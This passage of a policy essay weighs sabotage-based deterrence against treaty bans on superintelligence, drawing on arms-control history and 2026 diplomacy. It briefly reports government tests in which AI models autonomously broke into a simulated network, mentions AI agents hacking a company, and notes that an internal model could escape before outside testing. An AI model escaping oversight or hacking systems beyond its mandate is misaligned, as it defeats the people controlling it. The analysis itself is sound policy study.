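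Article XII puts limits on an attack. The attacker must use proportionate means, try to avoid harming civilians, and not use the attack to seize territory or overthrow a government. As soon as security allows, it must publicly explain what it is targeting and what would make it stop. Other members promise not to retaliate. The Council reviews the attack afterwards and can punish an unjustified one, but the United States and China could each veto a finding against itself.

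A state could also leave the treaty openly. The draft requires a year's notice, during which the departing state must hand over or disable its large chip clusters and its equipment for making AI chips. It would remain subject to Protective Actions after leaving. A government that wanted to build superintelligence would prefer to keep its chips, so this rule would mostly expose its intentions. Scher and colleagues mention stronger options that they left out of the draft. Countries could put their data centres on foreign soil, give each other switches that permanently shut down the chips, or make new chips that stop working unless several countries keep renewing a licence. Other governments could then stop a breakout by not renewing the licence. But this would work only for chips that had the lock, and a country's hospitals and banks would also depend on its rivals for renewals.

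The other proposals rely on measures they don't themselves contain when a powerful government breaks the rules. Under a national law, a court can send a company's chief executive to prison, but a president who wants superintelligence can ask the legislature to change the law. Hendrycks and colleagues mention a "joint off-switch" as a way to make MAIM more stable. Without one, each government would decide for itself when to attack, how hard and for how long.

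### Does every ban rest on a threat?

Supporters of deterrence can fairly say that the strictest treaty proposal, like their own, ultimately relies on the threat of sabotage. Scher and colleagues write that deterrence is "core to the effectiveness of the agreement". Hendrycks and Khoja call the tools of MAIM "scaffolding" for agreements that governments could enforce.

In the game, only leaders who put the risk from superintelligence below 9 percent have to be threatened to keep them from breaking out. Nobody has to threaten a government to keep it from releasing smallpox in its own capital. If both governments saw superintelligence the same way, they would need inspectors, and perhaps force against smaller countries or terrorists, but they wouldn't need to threaten each other. But leaders change, and a treaty meant to last for decades has to survive a president who thinks the danger is nonsense.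 That president would have to fear the consequences of breaking it.

Written rules could also make a threat work better, for reasons the economist Thomas Schelling studied in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960). He asked people where and when they would try to meet someone in New York if the two couldn't communicate. Many chose Grand Central Station, and nearly all chose noon. People who can't talk tend to settle on whatever stands out. Schelling argued that enemies in a limited war bargain tacitly in the same way. Both sides can recognise a limit of no poison gas, but a limit of a little gas doesn't work because neither knows how much the other would consider a little.

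Progress toward superintelligence is gradual, so there are few obvious places to set a limit. A ceiling of 10²⁴ operations is no more obvious a limit than 10²⁵, which European law uses to identify the riskiest models, or 10²⁶, which California uses. Rivals who never discussed the limit could easily have different ones in mind. A treaty would settle which limit applied, and would make some violations easy for anyone to see, such as expelling inspectors.

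Agreed rules also help with the other half of a threat, the promise to leave the target alone if it complies. Article XII would require an attacker to announce its conditions for stopping, so the target government would know how to end the attack. Other countries would also be more willing to join sanctions against a state that had broken a rule it had signed than against one that had only alarmed the United States.

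But an American president seems very unlikely to accept the destruction of a data centre in Tennessee because a treaty said the attack was not provocative. Legal authority for force can also tempt governments to use force. The United States and Britain justified their 2003 invasion of Iraq partly with UN resolutions on disarmament, although other members of the Security Council read the resolutions differently. Since the draft treaty treats any unapproved run above the limit as an attempt to build superintelligence, a government looking for an excuse to attack might cite a project that cost a few million dollars. The rule on proportionate force should prevent this, but the attacker would be the first to interpret that rule.

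Bans and threats can therefore support each other once a treaty exists, but they may conflict before then. Scher and colleagues want governments to avoid building secret data centres, because these would make a later agreement harder to verify. The threat of sabotage gives governments a strong reason to build them. Hendrycks and Khoja expect the threat to push rivals towards openness instead. Both reactions are plausible, and a government might well show inspectors its commercial sites while hiding a military one.

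The resilience that Mazarr and Frelinger and Mueller recommend would make it harder to enforce either approach. A data centre that can survive a nervous rival's attack can also survive one by countries enforcing a treaty. If governments followed this advice and later decided to ban superintelligence, they would have to rely much more on sanctions, shared switches and the fear of losing control.

### Would sabotage work, and could it work twice?

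The case for cyber sabotage looks stronger than it did when Hendrycks and colleagues proposed it. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, built a simulated company network called Zero Energy without deliberately leaving a way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both OpenAI models broke into it in every completed run, with no human help. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. As recently as April, the notable achievement was an attack on a small, weakly defended network. According to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026), the fastest successful run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and used about $50 of computing.

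The test was easier than a real attack in some ways. Thesis9 notes that no security team was watching the network, and that an error in the setup gave GPT-6.2 Astra a head start. AISI also switched off the models' safeguards against misuse, but that matters less here because a government's own hackers could probably get a model without safeguards. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* shows the limits better. On its tests of finding and exploiting flaws in real systems, GPT-6 Astra succeeded at 39 percent of the hard tasks, up from 17 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol, but solved none in the most difficult category. A laboratory that feared foreign sabotage would try to make its own systems that difficult to attack.

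These results also suggest a problem for deterrence. A government would most want to sabotage a rival that was ahead in AI, and that rival could use its better models to find and fix its own weaknesses. GPT-5.6 Sol never broke into a network that its successors broke into every time, so being one generation behind can make a great difference. If a country was behind, its cyberattacks might stop working just when it needed them. Mazarr argues more broadly that a country could prevent an attack altogether if it reached superintelligence before its rival attacked.

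Sabotage would also have to work repeatedly. If each operation had a 90 percent chance of stopping a project, the chance of stopping five attempts in a row would be 59 percent. Later operations would probably be harder, because the victim would investigate the first failure and fix the weakness that allowed it. The attacker could develop new methods, but might not find them in time. A treaty that took away the violator's chips after the first offence would not depend on repeated sabotage.

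Cheap hacking also increases the risk of blaming the wrong state. If an attack costs $50, criminals, activists and smaller countries can try it too. A government whose largest data centre has just failed will want to blame someone, and it may choose the rival that has openly threatened such attacks.

### Could it start a war?

A missile strike is less likely than a cyberattack to fail unnoticed. Hendrycks and colleagues say that nobody can currently defend an above-ground data centre from hypersonic missiles. Mazarr replies that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. These claims are compatible. A country could probably destroy a few of the largest sites with conventional missiles, which would delay its rival's project but not end it. It would also be attacking the territory of a nuclear power, whose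 radar operators couldn't tell whether the incoming warheads were nuclear.

The game roughly shows when a government might take this risk. Suppose a state discovers that its rival is racing, the chance of catastrophe is 5 percent, and a strike would certainly stop the rival. The strike would return both states to a payoff of 0 unless it started a nuclear war, in which case the state's payoff would be −100. If the state could still join the race on equal terms, its expected payoff from racing would be −5, so a strike would make sense only if the chance of nuclear war was below 5 percent. If it was too late to catch up, its expected payoff from doing nothing would be −14.5, so a strike would make sense if the chance of war was below 14.5 percent.

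A government that discovers a breakout late, or has no serious AI programme of its own, would therefore accept more danger. Hendrycks and Khoja write that a country such as Russia might prefer outright preventive war if it lost hope of disrupting its rivals' projects or stealing their best models. This is a reason to limit chips and training early, when a government that finds a violation still has milder options. The threat is also less credible at the start of a race, when most governments would rather compete than risk a nuclear war.

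Sarah Kreps, writing in the same collection as Brundage, worries more about a long wait. She thinks the greatest danger lies in the uncertain period before AGI arrives, when states can't tell how close their rivals are. She concludes that getting through this period quickly, with enough openness for governments to follow one another's progress, might be safer than prolonging it. This is a serious objection to a ban, which would deliberately keep the world just short of the most dangerous systems for years. But her argument is mainly about uncertainty, which a ban with good inspections might reduce more than a race would. A ban without them would give governments decades in which to suspect one another. Kreps also admits that the openness she counts on creates its own prisoner's dilemma, because a country that opens up while its rival stays secret may be at a disadvantage.

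### When inspection helps the attacker

Inspectors have to see enough to catch cheating, but what they see may also help their government attack the country they inspect. The political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman examined this problem in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020). If any inspection thorough enough to be useful would also reveal too much to be safe, two countries may fail to reach an agreement that both would like.

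One example is Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War. UN inspectors were supposed to make sure that Saddam Hussein had given up his most dangerous weapons, but he also had to worry that the inspectors would help his enemies find and kill him. The worry was reasonable. In December 1998, the United States and Britain bombed Iraq after the inspectors reported that Iraq was not cooperating. In 1999, American newspapers reported that the United States had used the inspections to spy on his security services.

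In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Vaynman and Tristan Volpe argue that AI is an especially bad case for arms control. Civilian and military AI often use the same technology, so to tell them apart, inspectors would have to look into a country's economic and military secrets. Vaynman and Volpe suggest that leading countries and companies form a cartel and agree to make military AI visibly different, for example by running it on separate hardware. This would make inspections less intrusive, but it wouldn't stop a company from building superintelligence on the civilian side.

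Inspectors checking a cap on computing power would need less information than Vaynman and Volpe fear, mostly how many chips a site had and what kind of work the chips were doing. A visit would also reveal less at the largest data centres, which rivals can already see from space, than at smaller or military sites.

Threats of sabotage make this problem worse by giving governments good reason to keep inspectors out. Mazarr's proposed promise not to attack would make inspections less frightening, but it would need an exception for a state caught building superintelligence, or other states could not use force to uphold the ban. A nervous government would give more weight to that exception than to the promise.

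## What past bans and tacit restraints show

Leaders suspected arms inspectors of spying before Saddam Hussein did, and that suspicion delayed a ban on nuclear tests for years. Governments have still limited weapons many times, with and without inspectors. The table compares four of these cases.

| Case | Declared or tacit? | Could others check? | Time to agree | Did it hold? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
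| Nuclear test moratorium, 1958–61 | Matching announcements, no treaty | Yes for tests in the air, not reliably for small underground tests | Seven months | For almost three years |
| Biological Weapons Convention, 1972 | Treaty | No | Under four years | The Soviet Union secretly violated it |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty, 1968 | Treaty | Yes, at declared sites | Between six and seven years | Mostly |
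| No gas warfare between the main European powers, 1939–45 | Treaty, backed by fear of retaliation | Yes for use, no for stockpiles | Six weeks | Yes, but Italy and Japan used gas elsewhere |

### Almost three years without nuclear tests

The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain exploded 231 nuclear weapons in the atmosphere between 1953 and 1958, as Burr and Montford recount in *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963* (2003). Radioactive fallout frightened people around the world. At the end of March 1958 the Soviet Union announced that it would stop testing, which put pressure on the other two to follow.

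That summer, scientists from both sides met in Geneva to work out whether a country could test in secret. They concluded that 170 monitoring posts would detect explosions in the air down to one kiloton, and 90 percent of underground explosions down to five kilotons. The day after they finished, President Eisenhower offered to stop testing for a year if the Soviet Union and Britain did the same. All three countries hurried through more tests in September and October before the moratorium began.

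No treaty bound the United States and the Soviet Union to their pause in nuclear testing. At the end of 1959, Eisenhower announced that the United States considered itself free to test again, though it would give notice first. For the next 20 months, each side held back mainly because it expected the other to do the same.

Meanwhile they tried to negotiate a permanent ban. Instruments could not always distinguish a small underground test from an earthquake, so the Americans wanted to send inspectors to suspicious sites, at one stage 20 times a year. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, usually offered three inspections, and for a time none. New but misleading American data then suggested that the Geneva scientists had been too optimistic about detecting underground tests, which made agreement harder. The two sides still came close to a deal by the spring of 1960, but then the Soviet Union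 shot down an American spy plane over its territory.

The Soviet Union resumed nuclear testing on 1 September 1961, during a crisis over Berlin. It carried out 31 tests in three months and exploded the largest bomb in history, according to the JFK Library's *Nuclear Test Ban Treaty*. A series like that takes a long time to prepare, so Soviet scientists were probably getting ready while the moratorium still held.

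Governments eventually agreed on a nuclear test ban by narrowing it. In July 1963, negotiators in Moscow took only 12 days to agree to end tests in the air, underwater and in space. They left out underground tests, so the treaty didn't require inspectors. By then Kennedy would have considered five or six inspections a year, and Khrushchev had hinted at two or three, but the number may not have been the real obstacle to a full ban. Khrushchev later wrote that inspectors "would have discovered that we were in a relatively weak position".

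Under the 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty, the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain stopped testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere. France and China did not sign and carried on for years, while the superpowers kept improving their weapons through underground tests, which the treaty allowed. An AI treaty could make a similar compromise by covering only the largest data centres, which satellites can already find. Governments might agree to that quickly, but research would continue at smaller sites.

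Supporters of an AI treaty could easily copy the Geneva conference. American and Chinese engineers could work together to test ways of monitoring chips before their governments had agreed to limit anything. But developers given ten weeks' notice of a halt would probably start the biggest training runs they could, as the nuclear powers rushed to test weapons in the autumn of 1958 before their moratorium.

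### A treaty without inspectors

The Biological Weapons Convention avoided the dispute over inspectors by leaving out inspections. The United States announced in November 1969 that it was ending its programme to develop such weapons. Britain, which had also given them up, drafted a treaty that would have banned research and allowed on-site checks. *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union* (Leitenberg, 2014) explains that American and Soviet negotiators removed both provisions. The final text, signed in April 1972, banned developing, making and storing the weapons.

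A few months earlier, the Soviet leadership had approved a huge expansion of its own programme. The programme grew to include 40 to 50 facilities, some of them run by a supposedly civilian organisation called Biopreparat. Several factories were ready to start producing biological agents by the thousands of tons within a year of being ordered to.

Other governments had clues about the programme. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. *Epidemiological indicators of accidental laboratory-origin outbreaks* recounts that Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat and refused to let independent scientists investigate. The University of Maryland research centre CISSM (2019) attributes the programme's exposure mainly to one well-placed defector, who reached Britain in 1989.

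The United States and Britain could not get the Soviet biological weapons programme closed. They raised it with Soviet leaders as many as 15 times between May 1990 and July 1991, but President Gorbachev, who knew about it, denied that it existed. Boris Yeltsin admitted it in 1992 and promised to abolish it, but talks on opening the military laboratories failed in 1996. Three of the laboratories were still closed to outsiders when Leitenberg wrote.

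Requiring inspections might not have prevented all this, because the Soviet Union might well have refused to sign, leaving no treaty at all. The case is better evidence of how long a determined government can hide a large project. The Soviet Union hid its project for 17 years, and a country violating an AI treaty might need only one or two. A big data centre is much easier to spot than a germ laboratory, but the research that Scher and colleagues want to ban would be about as easy to hide as biological research.

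The United States had the opposite problem, because it had stopped its programme but could not prove it. American agencies had made this harder by using a double agent to tell Moscow, falsely, that the programme was continuing in secret. Leitenberg interviewed former Soviet officials and concluded that the lie had not influenced their government's decision to cheat. But under a treaty without inspectors, a government has little besides its spies to tell whether a rival is complying.

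### Unequal duties, with inspections

The Non-Proliferation Treaty lets five countries keep nuclear weapons: the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China. The other members promise not to acquire any and let the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspect their nuclear sites. In return, they can use nuclear power, and the five promise to negotiate disarmament. *The NPT Is Dead, Long Live the NPT!* (2026), from the German foreign-policy institute SWP, argues that a country gives up the bomb mainly because it expects its neighbours to do the same.

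The Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty has 191 members. SWP counts more than 20 countries that have considered getting nuclear weapons since it took effect in 1970, and of these only India, Pakistan and North Korea have them today. India and Pakistan never joined, and North Korea is the only country that has left. *Has the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty Limited The Spread of Nuclear Weapons*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that no country has built a bomb while subject to the treaty and its inspections.

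For half a century, the United States helped limit the spread of nuclear weapons by promising to defend countries such as Germany and Japan, which gave them less need for a bomb of their own. SWP worries that some allies now doubt this promise and are discussing nuclear weapons, although none is known to have decided to build any. In spring 2026, the review conference of the Non-Proliferation Treaty ended without agreement for the third time in a row. SWP still expects the treaty to survive, because almost every government wants to limit the number of nuclear powers.

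Accepting inspectors does not guarantee safety from attack. When the United States and Israel attacked Iran in 2026, they said they were stopping it from getting the bomb. Critics objected that the two countries had bombed declared sites where the IAEA had found no sign that Iran was diverting nuclear material. A government deciding whether to register its data centres with an international agency would have reason to take this into account.

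For most countries, a treaty on superintelligence would be a bargain similar to the Non-Proliferation Treaty. They would give up something they could not build anyway and keep access to existing AI. The Non-Proliferation Treaty is good evidence that such countries would join. It is much weaker evidence about the United States and China, because it let the leading nuclear powers keep their weapons, while a compute cap would also stop the countries leading in AI.

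### Would they have held back anyway?

The treaty's record may make it look more effective than it is, because countries chose whether to join. Statisticians call this a selection problem. Suppose that a treaty has no effect, and that ninety countries that never wanted a bomb sign it while ten that want one stay out. If five of those ten later build bombs, half of the outsiders and none of the members will have nuclear weapons, and the treaty will seem to have worked.

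CSIS's *Statistically Identifying the NPT's Effect on Nuclear Proliferation* reviews attempts to isolate the treaty's effect. Of 13 statistical studies, six linked the treaty to less proliferation, while seven found mixed results or no significant relationship. CSIS considers *Do Arms Control Treaties Work?* (2016), by the political scientists Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu, the most convincing attempt. They estimated how likely each country was to ratify the treaty in each year, given its circumstances, then compared members with non-members that had otherwise looked very similar.

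Non-members had a 6.65 percent chance of pursuing nuclear weapons in a given year, and members had a 1.14 percent chance. With ten countries deciding independently, the chance that at least one was pursuing the bomb in a given year would be about 50 percent outside the treaty and 11 percent inside it:

1 − (1 − 0.0665)¹⁰ ≈ 50%

1 − (1 − 0.0114)¹⁰ ≈ 11%

Fuhrmann and Lupu could match countries only on what researchers can observe, and a government that secretly wants a bomb tries to hide it. They found that hidden differences between countries would have to be quite large to reverse their result. CSIS calls the study strong evidence if one accepts this finding, but says nobody can be sure the treaty caused the difference they found. The comparison might also understate the treaty's effect, because a country outside the treaty may have felt less need for a bomb once its neighbours had joined.

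CSIS also describes how the treaty could restrain a government that regrets its predecessor's decision to join. The new leaders are free to leave, but expelling the inspectors would reveal their plans to countries that might punish them. An AI treaty could restrain a later president in the same way if other countries had time to react.

A ban on superintelligence would need a better record than the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The world has so far survived three new nuclear powers since 1970, but if Miotti is right about superintelligence, the world might not survive one violation of a ban.

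### Why armies left their gas in storage

The Hague agreements of 1899 and 1907 banned poison gas before anyone had used it on a large scale, but Germany released chlorine at Ypres in Belgium in April 1915. Germany could claim to have kept to the wording of the 1899 declaration, which covered projectiles that spread gas, because it had released the chlorine from cylinders. The other main powers soon used gas as well.

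The Geneva Protocol of 1925 banned the use of chemical and biological weapons, but countries could still make and store them (Grunden and Tuovinen, 2025, *Legacy and impact of the 1925 Geneva Protocol*). The protocol had no inspectors or penalties. It stopped protecting a country that used gas first, so in practice members were promising not to be the first to use these weapons.

The main European powers did not use gas against one another's armies in the Second World War, although the Nazis murdered people with it in their death camps. Germany even had new nerve agents, tabun and sarin. *Why Were Chemical Weapons Not Used in World War II* (Legro, 2000) gives several reasons. Many of the latest agents were not ready when the war began, Germany was winning without them, and raw materials were running short. German commanders also feared retaliation. Churchill had publicly threatened in 1942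 to use gas on German cities if Germany used it against the Soviet Union. EuropeNow's *Holding Their Breath* (2024), a review of Marion Girard Dorsey's history of Allied policy, likewise says that enemy use was always going to trigger Western use.

Countries that could not retaliate were less safe. Italy used mustard gas in Ethiopia from 1935, and Japan used chemical weapons in China on more than 2,000 occasions. Italy had ratified the protocol, so its promise alone was not enough. But fear of retaliation can't fully explain restraint either. According to a 2013 article from the American Legion, a veterans' organisation, countries with chemical weapons fought scores of wars without using them against enemies that had none.

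The Geneva Protocol's ban on using poison gas is the best case for combining a written ban with a threat. The protocol made clear what was forbidden, and the threat of retaliation gave governments a reason to comply. But soldiers would have recognised a gas attack within minutes, and their own side could have answered in kind. A country that lost the race to superintelligence might find out too late and have no means of retaliating.

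The 1925 Geneva Protocol, which banned the use of biological weapons in war, had an unintended effect in Japan. Shiro Ishii, an army doctor, read a report on it and argued that biological weapons must be powerful, because otherwise nobody would have banned them. The army let him set up a programme that experimented on prisoners and spread disease in China. Campaigners against superintelligence run a similar risk when they explain how much power it could bring, because an ambitious leader might be persuaded of that power but ignore their warnings about the danger.

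### How a ban becomes normal

Many governments obey rules that nobody could force on them. Finnemore and Sikkink (1998), in *International Norm Dynamics and Political Change*, attribute this to norms, or shared standards of proper behaviour. A norm emerges when campaigners persuade some governments to adopt it. If enough do so to reach a tipping point, others follow quickly, partly to look respectable. Eventually people internalise the norm and stop arguing about it, as with women's right to vote, which few people debate today.

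Campaigners for women's suffrage needed more than 80 years, from 1848 to 1930, to persuade 20 countries. About 48 more followed in the next 20 years. The campaign against landmines moved much faster. By May 1997 about 60 countries supported a ban, and by the end of that year more than 120 had accepted a treaty. In both cases the tipping point came when about a third of the world's countries supported the change. Finnemore and Sikkink say the tipping point rarely comes earlier, but they can't predict when it will come, and many norms never reach it.

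They also stress that some countries are critical, meaning that the norm can't achieve its purpose without them. The landmine ban spread even though the United States refused to join, and every country that gave up mines made its own fields safer. But a superintelligence ban signed by 120 countries would achieve very little without the United States and China.

One sign of a norm is that those who break it feel they have to explain themselves, as the United States did when it kept its landmines in South Korea. Leading AI companies still present superintelligence as an ambition to be proud of, so the norm against building it is at most emerging. But public opinion can affect leaders well before a norm is secure. In 1954 Eisenhower saw a nuclear test moratorium as a way to improve his country's image, complaining that "everybody seems to think that we're skunks, saber-rattlers and warmongers".

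In *The Nuclear Taboo* (2007), the political scientist Nina Tannenwald studied the unwritten rule against using nuclear weapons. Fear of retaliation explains much of the restraint since 1945, but the United States also held back when it had little to fear, including in the first years after the war, when it alone had the bomb. Tannenwald argues that officials gradually came to see using nuclear weapons as wrong as well as dangerous. In 1953 the secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, still wanted to get rid of the taboo. By the Gulf War of 1991, American leaders hardly considered using the bomb. She gives much of the credit to protesters and to countries without nuclear weapons, and says arms control treaties later reinforced their views.

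Other researchers doubt that the nuclear taboo is so strong. In *Atomic Aversion* (2013), Daryl Press, Scott Sagan and Benjamin Valentino asked Americans about a strike on a terrorist laboratory. Fewer than one in five preferred a nuclear strike when it was as likely to work as a conventional one, but about half did when it was twice as likely to work. If people think this way, a taboo on superintelligence could weaken as soon as voters believed the technology would cure cancer or win a war.

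### Which comes first, the habit or the rule?

The superpowers tacitly stopped testing nuclear weapons before they had a treaty. The moratorium gave them time to negotiate one, but it ended before they agreed. With poison gas, the written ban came first, and fear of retaliation later made governments respect it. The taboo against using nuclear weapons has largely taken the place of a written ban, since no nuclear-armed state has joined the 2017 treaty that prohibits them.

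Tacit restraint can also replace a written rule. New START, the last treaty limiting the long-range nuclear forces of the United States and Russia, expired in February 2026 without a successor. If the two countries now keep their arsenals at about the same size, they will do so by choice, but SWP reports that many observers expect them to build more.

The unwritten rules that lasted longest were about using a weapon. After 1945, governments built tens of thousands of atomic bombs but used none in war, and the European powers kept large stocks of gas throughout the war. Everyone notices when a country uses such a weapon, so each side can hold back and be confident that the other is doing so too. Of the four cases, only the test moratorium involved rivals tacitly stopping development, and it collapsed.

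A government that wants to prevent superintelligence has to stop people from building it, and building is much harder to see than the use of a weapon. Tacit restraint is therefore a poor permanent substitute for a treaty, but it could be a good way to start. If Washington and Beijing announced matching halts to their largest training runs, they might gain a year or two to negotiate inspections, as long as they could confirm that the biggest data centres had actually stopped those runs.

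### How long agreement takes

The next table shows how long governments took to reach eight agreements, and when a similar effort begun in January 2027 would succeed at the same pace. For the moratorium, the starting date is the Soviet halt; for the biological treaty, a British proposal; for the Non-Proliferation Treaty, a UN resolution; and for the chemical treaty, the biological treaty's promise to keep negotiating. For the others, it is the start of talks.

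| Agreement | Started | Agreed | Time taken | Same pace from January 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Geneva Protocol | May 1925 | June 1925 | 6 weeks | February 2027 |
| Nuclear test moratorium | March 1958 | October 1958 | 7 months | August 2027 |
| Landmine ban | October 1996 | December 1997 | 14 months | March 2028 |
| Biological Weapons Convention | August 1968 | April 1972 | 3 years 8 months | September 2030 |
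| Non-Proliferation Treaty | December 1961 | July 1968 | 6 years 7 months | August 2033 |
| Limited Test Ban Treaty | May 1955 | August 1963 | 8 years 3 months | April 2035 |
| START nuclear arms treaty | June 1982 | July 1991 | 9 years 1 month | February 2036 |
| Chemical Weapons Convention | April 1972 | January 1993 | 20 years 9 months | October 2047 |

If superintelligence is ten years away, all but the slowest of these would be in time. If it arrives by the end of 2027, as in Cotra's naive extrapolation, only the protocol and the moratorium would be in time, and neither had inspectors. The landmine ban was quick partly because its supporters went ahead without the United States, Russia and China, which an AI treaty could not do.

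The table leaves out failures such as the Baruch Plan, so it makes arms control look faster than it is. Treaties also take time to enter into force after they are signed. The Biological Weapons Convention took almost three years, and the Chemical Weapons Convention took four. *If Anyone Builds It* points out that the IAEA was more than a decade old when the Non-Proliferation Treaty gave it new duties, while an AI treaty would have to create its inspectors from nothing.

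The test ban took eight years, but diplomats spent most of that time waiting for their leaders to want it. The Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 frightened both Kennedy and Khrushchev, and they had a treaty ten months later. An AI accident might have the same effect if it frightened leaders and still left them time to act.

### Where the comparison breaks down

Governments have usually restricted weapons after seeing the harm they do, and nobody has seen a superintelligence. When governments banned gas in 1925, they had seen what it did to soldiers in the First World War, and when they limited nuclear tests, scientists had found fallout in milk. Governments have occasionally acted earlier, as in 1995, when they banned lasers designed to blind people before any army had used them widely in battle. But armies had plenty of other weapons and gave up little by accepting that ban, while a government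 that gives up superintelligence may think it is losing the most useful invention in history.

In *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence* (2025), Scher lists further differences. Private companies develop AI, whereas governments own nuclear weapons. More capable AI is both more useful and more dangerous, so governments can't easily allow the benefits and ban the dangers, as they try to do with nuclear power. Scher treats past treaties only as a sign that governments have done similar things, and says they don't make an AI treaty easy.

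Scher's closest commercial precedent is the Montreal Protocol of 1987, which limited the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer. Companies made these chemicals and used them in refrigerators and spray cans, but he puts the whole market at around $10 billion, about what Anthropic alone now spends on computing in three months. Manufacturers could also develop and sell substitutes. AI companies could sell narrower systems, such as ones that design drugs, but their investors are paying for something much more general.

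Private ownership of AI labs makes inspections under a treaty easier, because a government can more easily order a company to admit inspectors than persuade its own generals to do so. Inspectors already visit commercial chemical plants under the Chemical Weapons Convention. Private ownership would help less if the armed forces took over the most advanced AI work.

Like Miotti, Scher thinks that a country could destroy itself by building superintelligence, which might make a ban easier to keep than past bans. Soviet leaders could believe that cheating on the Biological Weapons Convention made their country stronger, but leaders who agreed with Scher would expect cheating on a superintelligence ban to kill them.

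## Whether governments would agree

A ban without the United States would achieve little, and Donald Trump doesn't seem to share Scher's fear of superintelligence. ChinaTechNews.com's *China, US to open AI 'comm channel'* (2026) notes that he has repeatedly dismissed fears that AI could threaten humanity.

Many other governments have started to pay attention. The Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026) reports that AI came up in 128 of 194 speeches at the UN General Assembly in September 2026. Four years earlier, only five delegations mentioned it. In autumn 2026, groups of governments signed two declarations, and the United States and China agreed to hold talks. The table separates what governments wrote from what officials only said.

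| Date in 2026 | Step | Form | What it contains | Why it isn't a ban |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 21 September | Call for Control of Frontier AI Models | Signed text | Requests for testing, incident reports and a possible new institution | It sets no limit on development |
| 25–26 September | US–China dialogue and incident channel | Separate written announcements | Talks on risks and benefits, and a line for discussing incidents | Neither country gives anything up |
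| 9 November | Paris declaration | Signed text | Promises on evaluation, shutdown mechanisms and incident reports | It has no rule on when to stop a model |
| November | "Joint guardrails", after talks in Shenzhen | Spoken, by Trump | No details | Nobody has said what the guardrails are |
| November | Humans in military decisions, after the same talks | Spoken, by the US treasury secretary | A human always takes part | It covers how armies use AI, not what companies build |

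### Twenty countries ask for control

Leaders or foreign ministers of 20 countries and the president of the European Commission signed the Finnish president's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026). They want independent experts to test frontier models (the most capable AI models of their time) before companies release them, and governments to share reports of serious incidents. They also ask UN members to "explore creating an international institution" that could set standards, enable verification and "convene states when capability thresholds are crossed".

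The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would require a developer to get permission before starting a large training run. Under the Call, governments would meet only after somebody had already built a worrying model, and nobody would have to stop. Even that meeting is a long way off, because the signatories have only asked others to explore creating the body that would call it. Still, 20 governments have now asked for thresholds and verification in the same sentence, and a treaty would need both.

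Testing before release would also miss the models that laboratories use only internally. One of these could help design its successor, or escape, before any outside expert had seen it.

The signatories include Germany, Canada, Singapore, Kenya, South Africa and the United Arab Emirates. Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes call from 21 countries and the EU*, lists the United States, China, the United Kingdom, France, Japan and India among the important countries that had not signed by the following day. Few of the signatories have a leading AI developer, so they were mostly asking for limits on other countries' companies.

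The Netherlands could slow the whole AI industry by refusing to export the chipmaking machines made by ASML, a Dutch company. To do that, it would have to be willing to quarrel with the United States and hurt its most valuable company. The Call doesn't mention chips or computing power.

Campaigners were pleased but wanted more. Aguirre (2026), in *Statement*, called for every country to license AI companies, make their executives criminally liable for serious harm, and halt the most dangerous work, above all AI that improves itself. He also wanted countries to bar companies that failed basic safety requirements from their markets. A country with no AI industry could do that by itself, but its citizens would lose services they used every day, and losing a market as small as Moldova might barely affect an American company.

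### The companies go to the Security Council

On 23 September, France convened the UN Security Council's first meeting specifically about the safety risks of increasingly capable AI. The Council can act quickly when its five permanent members agree. In 2004 it ordered every country to pass laws keeping nuclear, chemical and biological weapons away from terrorists, seven months after George W. Bush proposed the idea. But any of the five can veto a resolution, and this meeting was only a briefing.

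The heads of two leading AI companies sounded more alarmed than most governments. *Heads of AI firms tell UN Security Council* (Borenstein and Peltz, 2026) quotes Sam Altman of OpenAI as saying, "We could lose control of the future to AI." Dario Amodei of Anthropic said that AI could be a risk to humanity as a whole if people managed it poorly.

Altman and Amodei made requests that were milder than their warnings. According to Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026), Altman wanted common standards for measuring what models can do and quick reporting of incidents. Amodei proposed narrow agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons. He also wanted systems that would let governments assess leading models and verify one another's commitments. Those systems would be useful groundwork for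 a stricter treaty.

Yoshua Bengio, who signed the *Statement on Superintelligence*, called for a shared definition of AI incidents and for agreements to promote AI that is safe by design. Xinhua doesn't report him asking the Council for a prohibition. Clément Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, which OpenAI's agents had hacked in July, worried about a few companies and countries having powerful AI when everyone else did not. He proposed more open-source AI, which would be hard to reconcile with a compute cap and impossible to reconcile with a single international developer.

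*China's AI firms DeepSeek, Moonshot invited to attend UN Security Council meeting* (Zhang, 2026) repeats a report that DeepSeek and Moonshot would also speak. Xinhua's accounts of the meeting mention only Bengio and the three Western executives.

Many governments that want to control AI also want to have their own. Among governments, France came closest to asking for a limit. Shang and Tan (2026), in *安理会讨论人工智能发展与安全风险应对*, report that its foreign minister, Jean-Noël Barrot, said AI's abilities must develop no faster than people's ability to understand, assess and control the risks. Taken literally, that would mean slowing down now. But Xinhua's *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly* (2026) reports that a day earlier President Macron had told the General Assembly that every region should build its own computing power and language models, and that France intended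 to take part in the race.

Russia's representative said that each country should decide its own controls and that any international dialogue should work by consensus. Together with the American position, this makes a binding Council resolution very unlikely.

### What the companies signed in Paris

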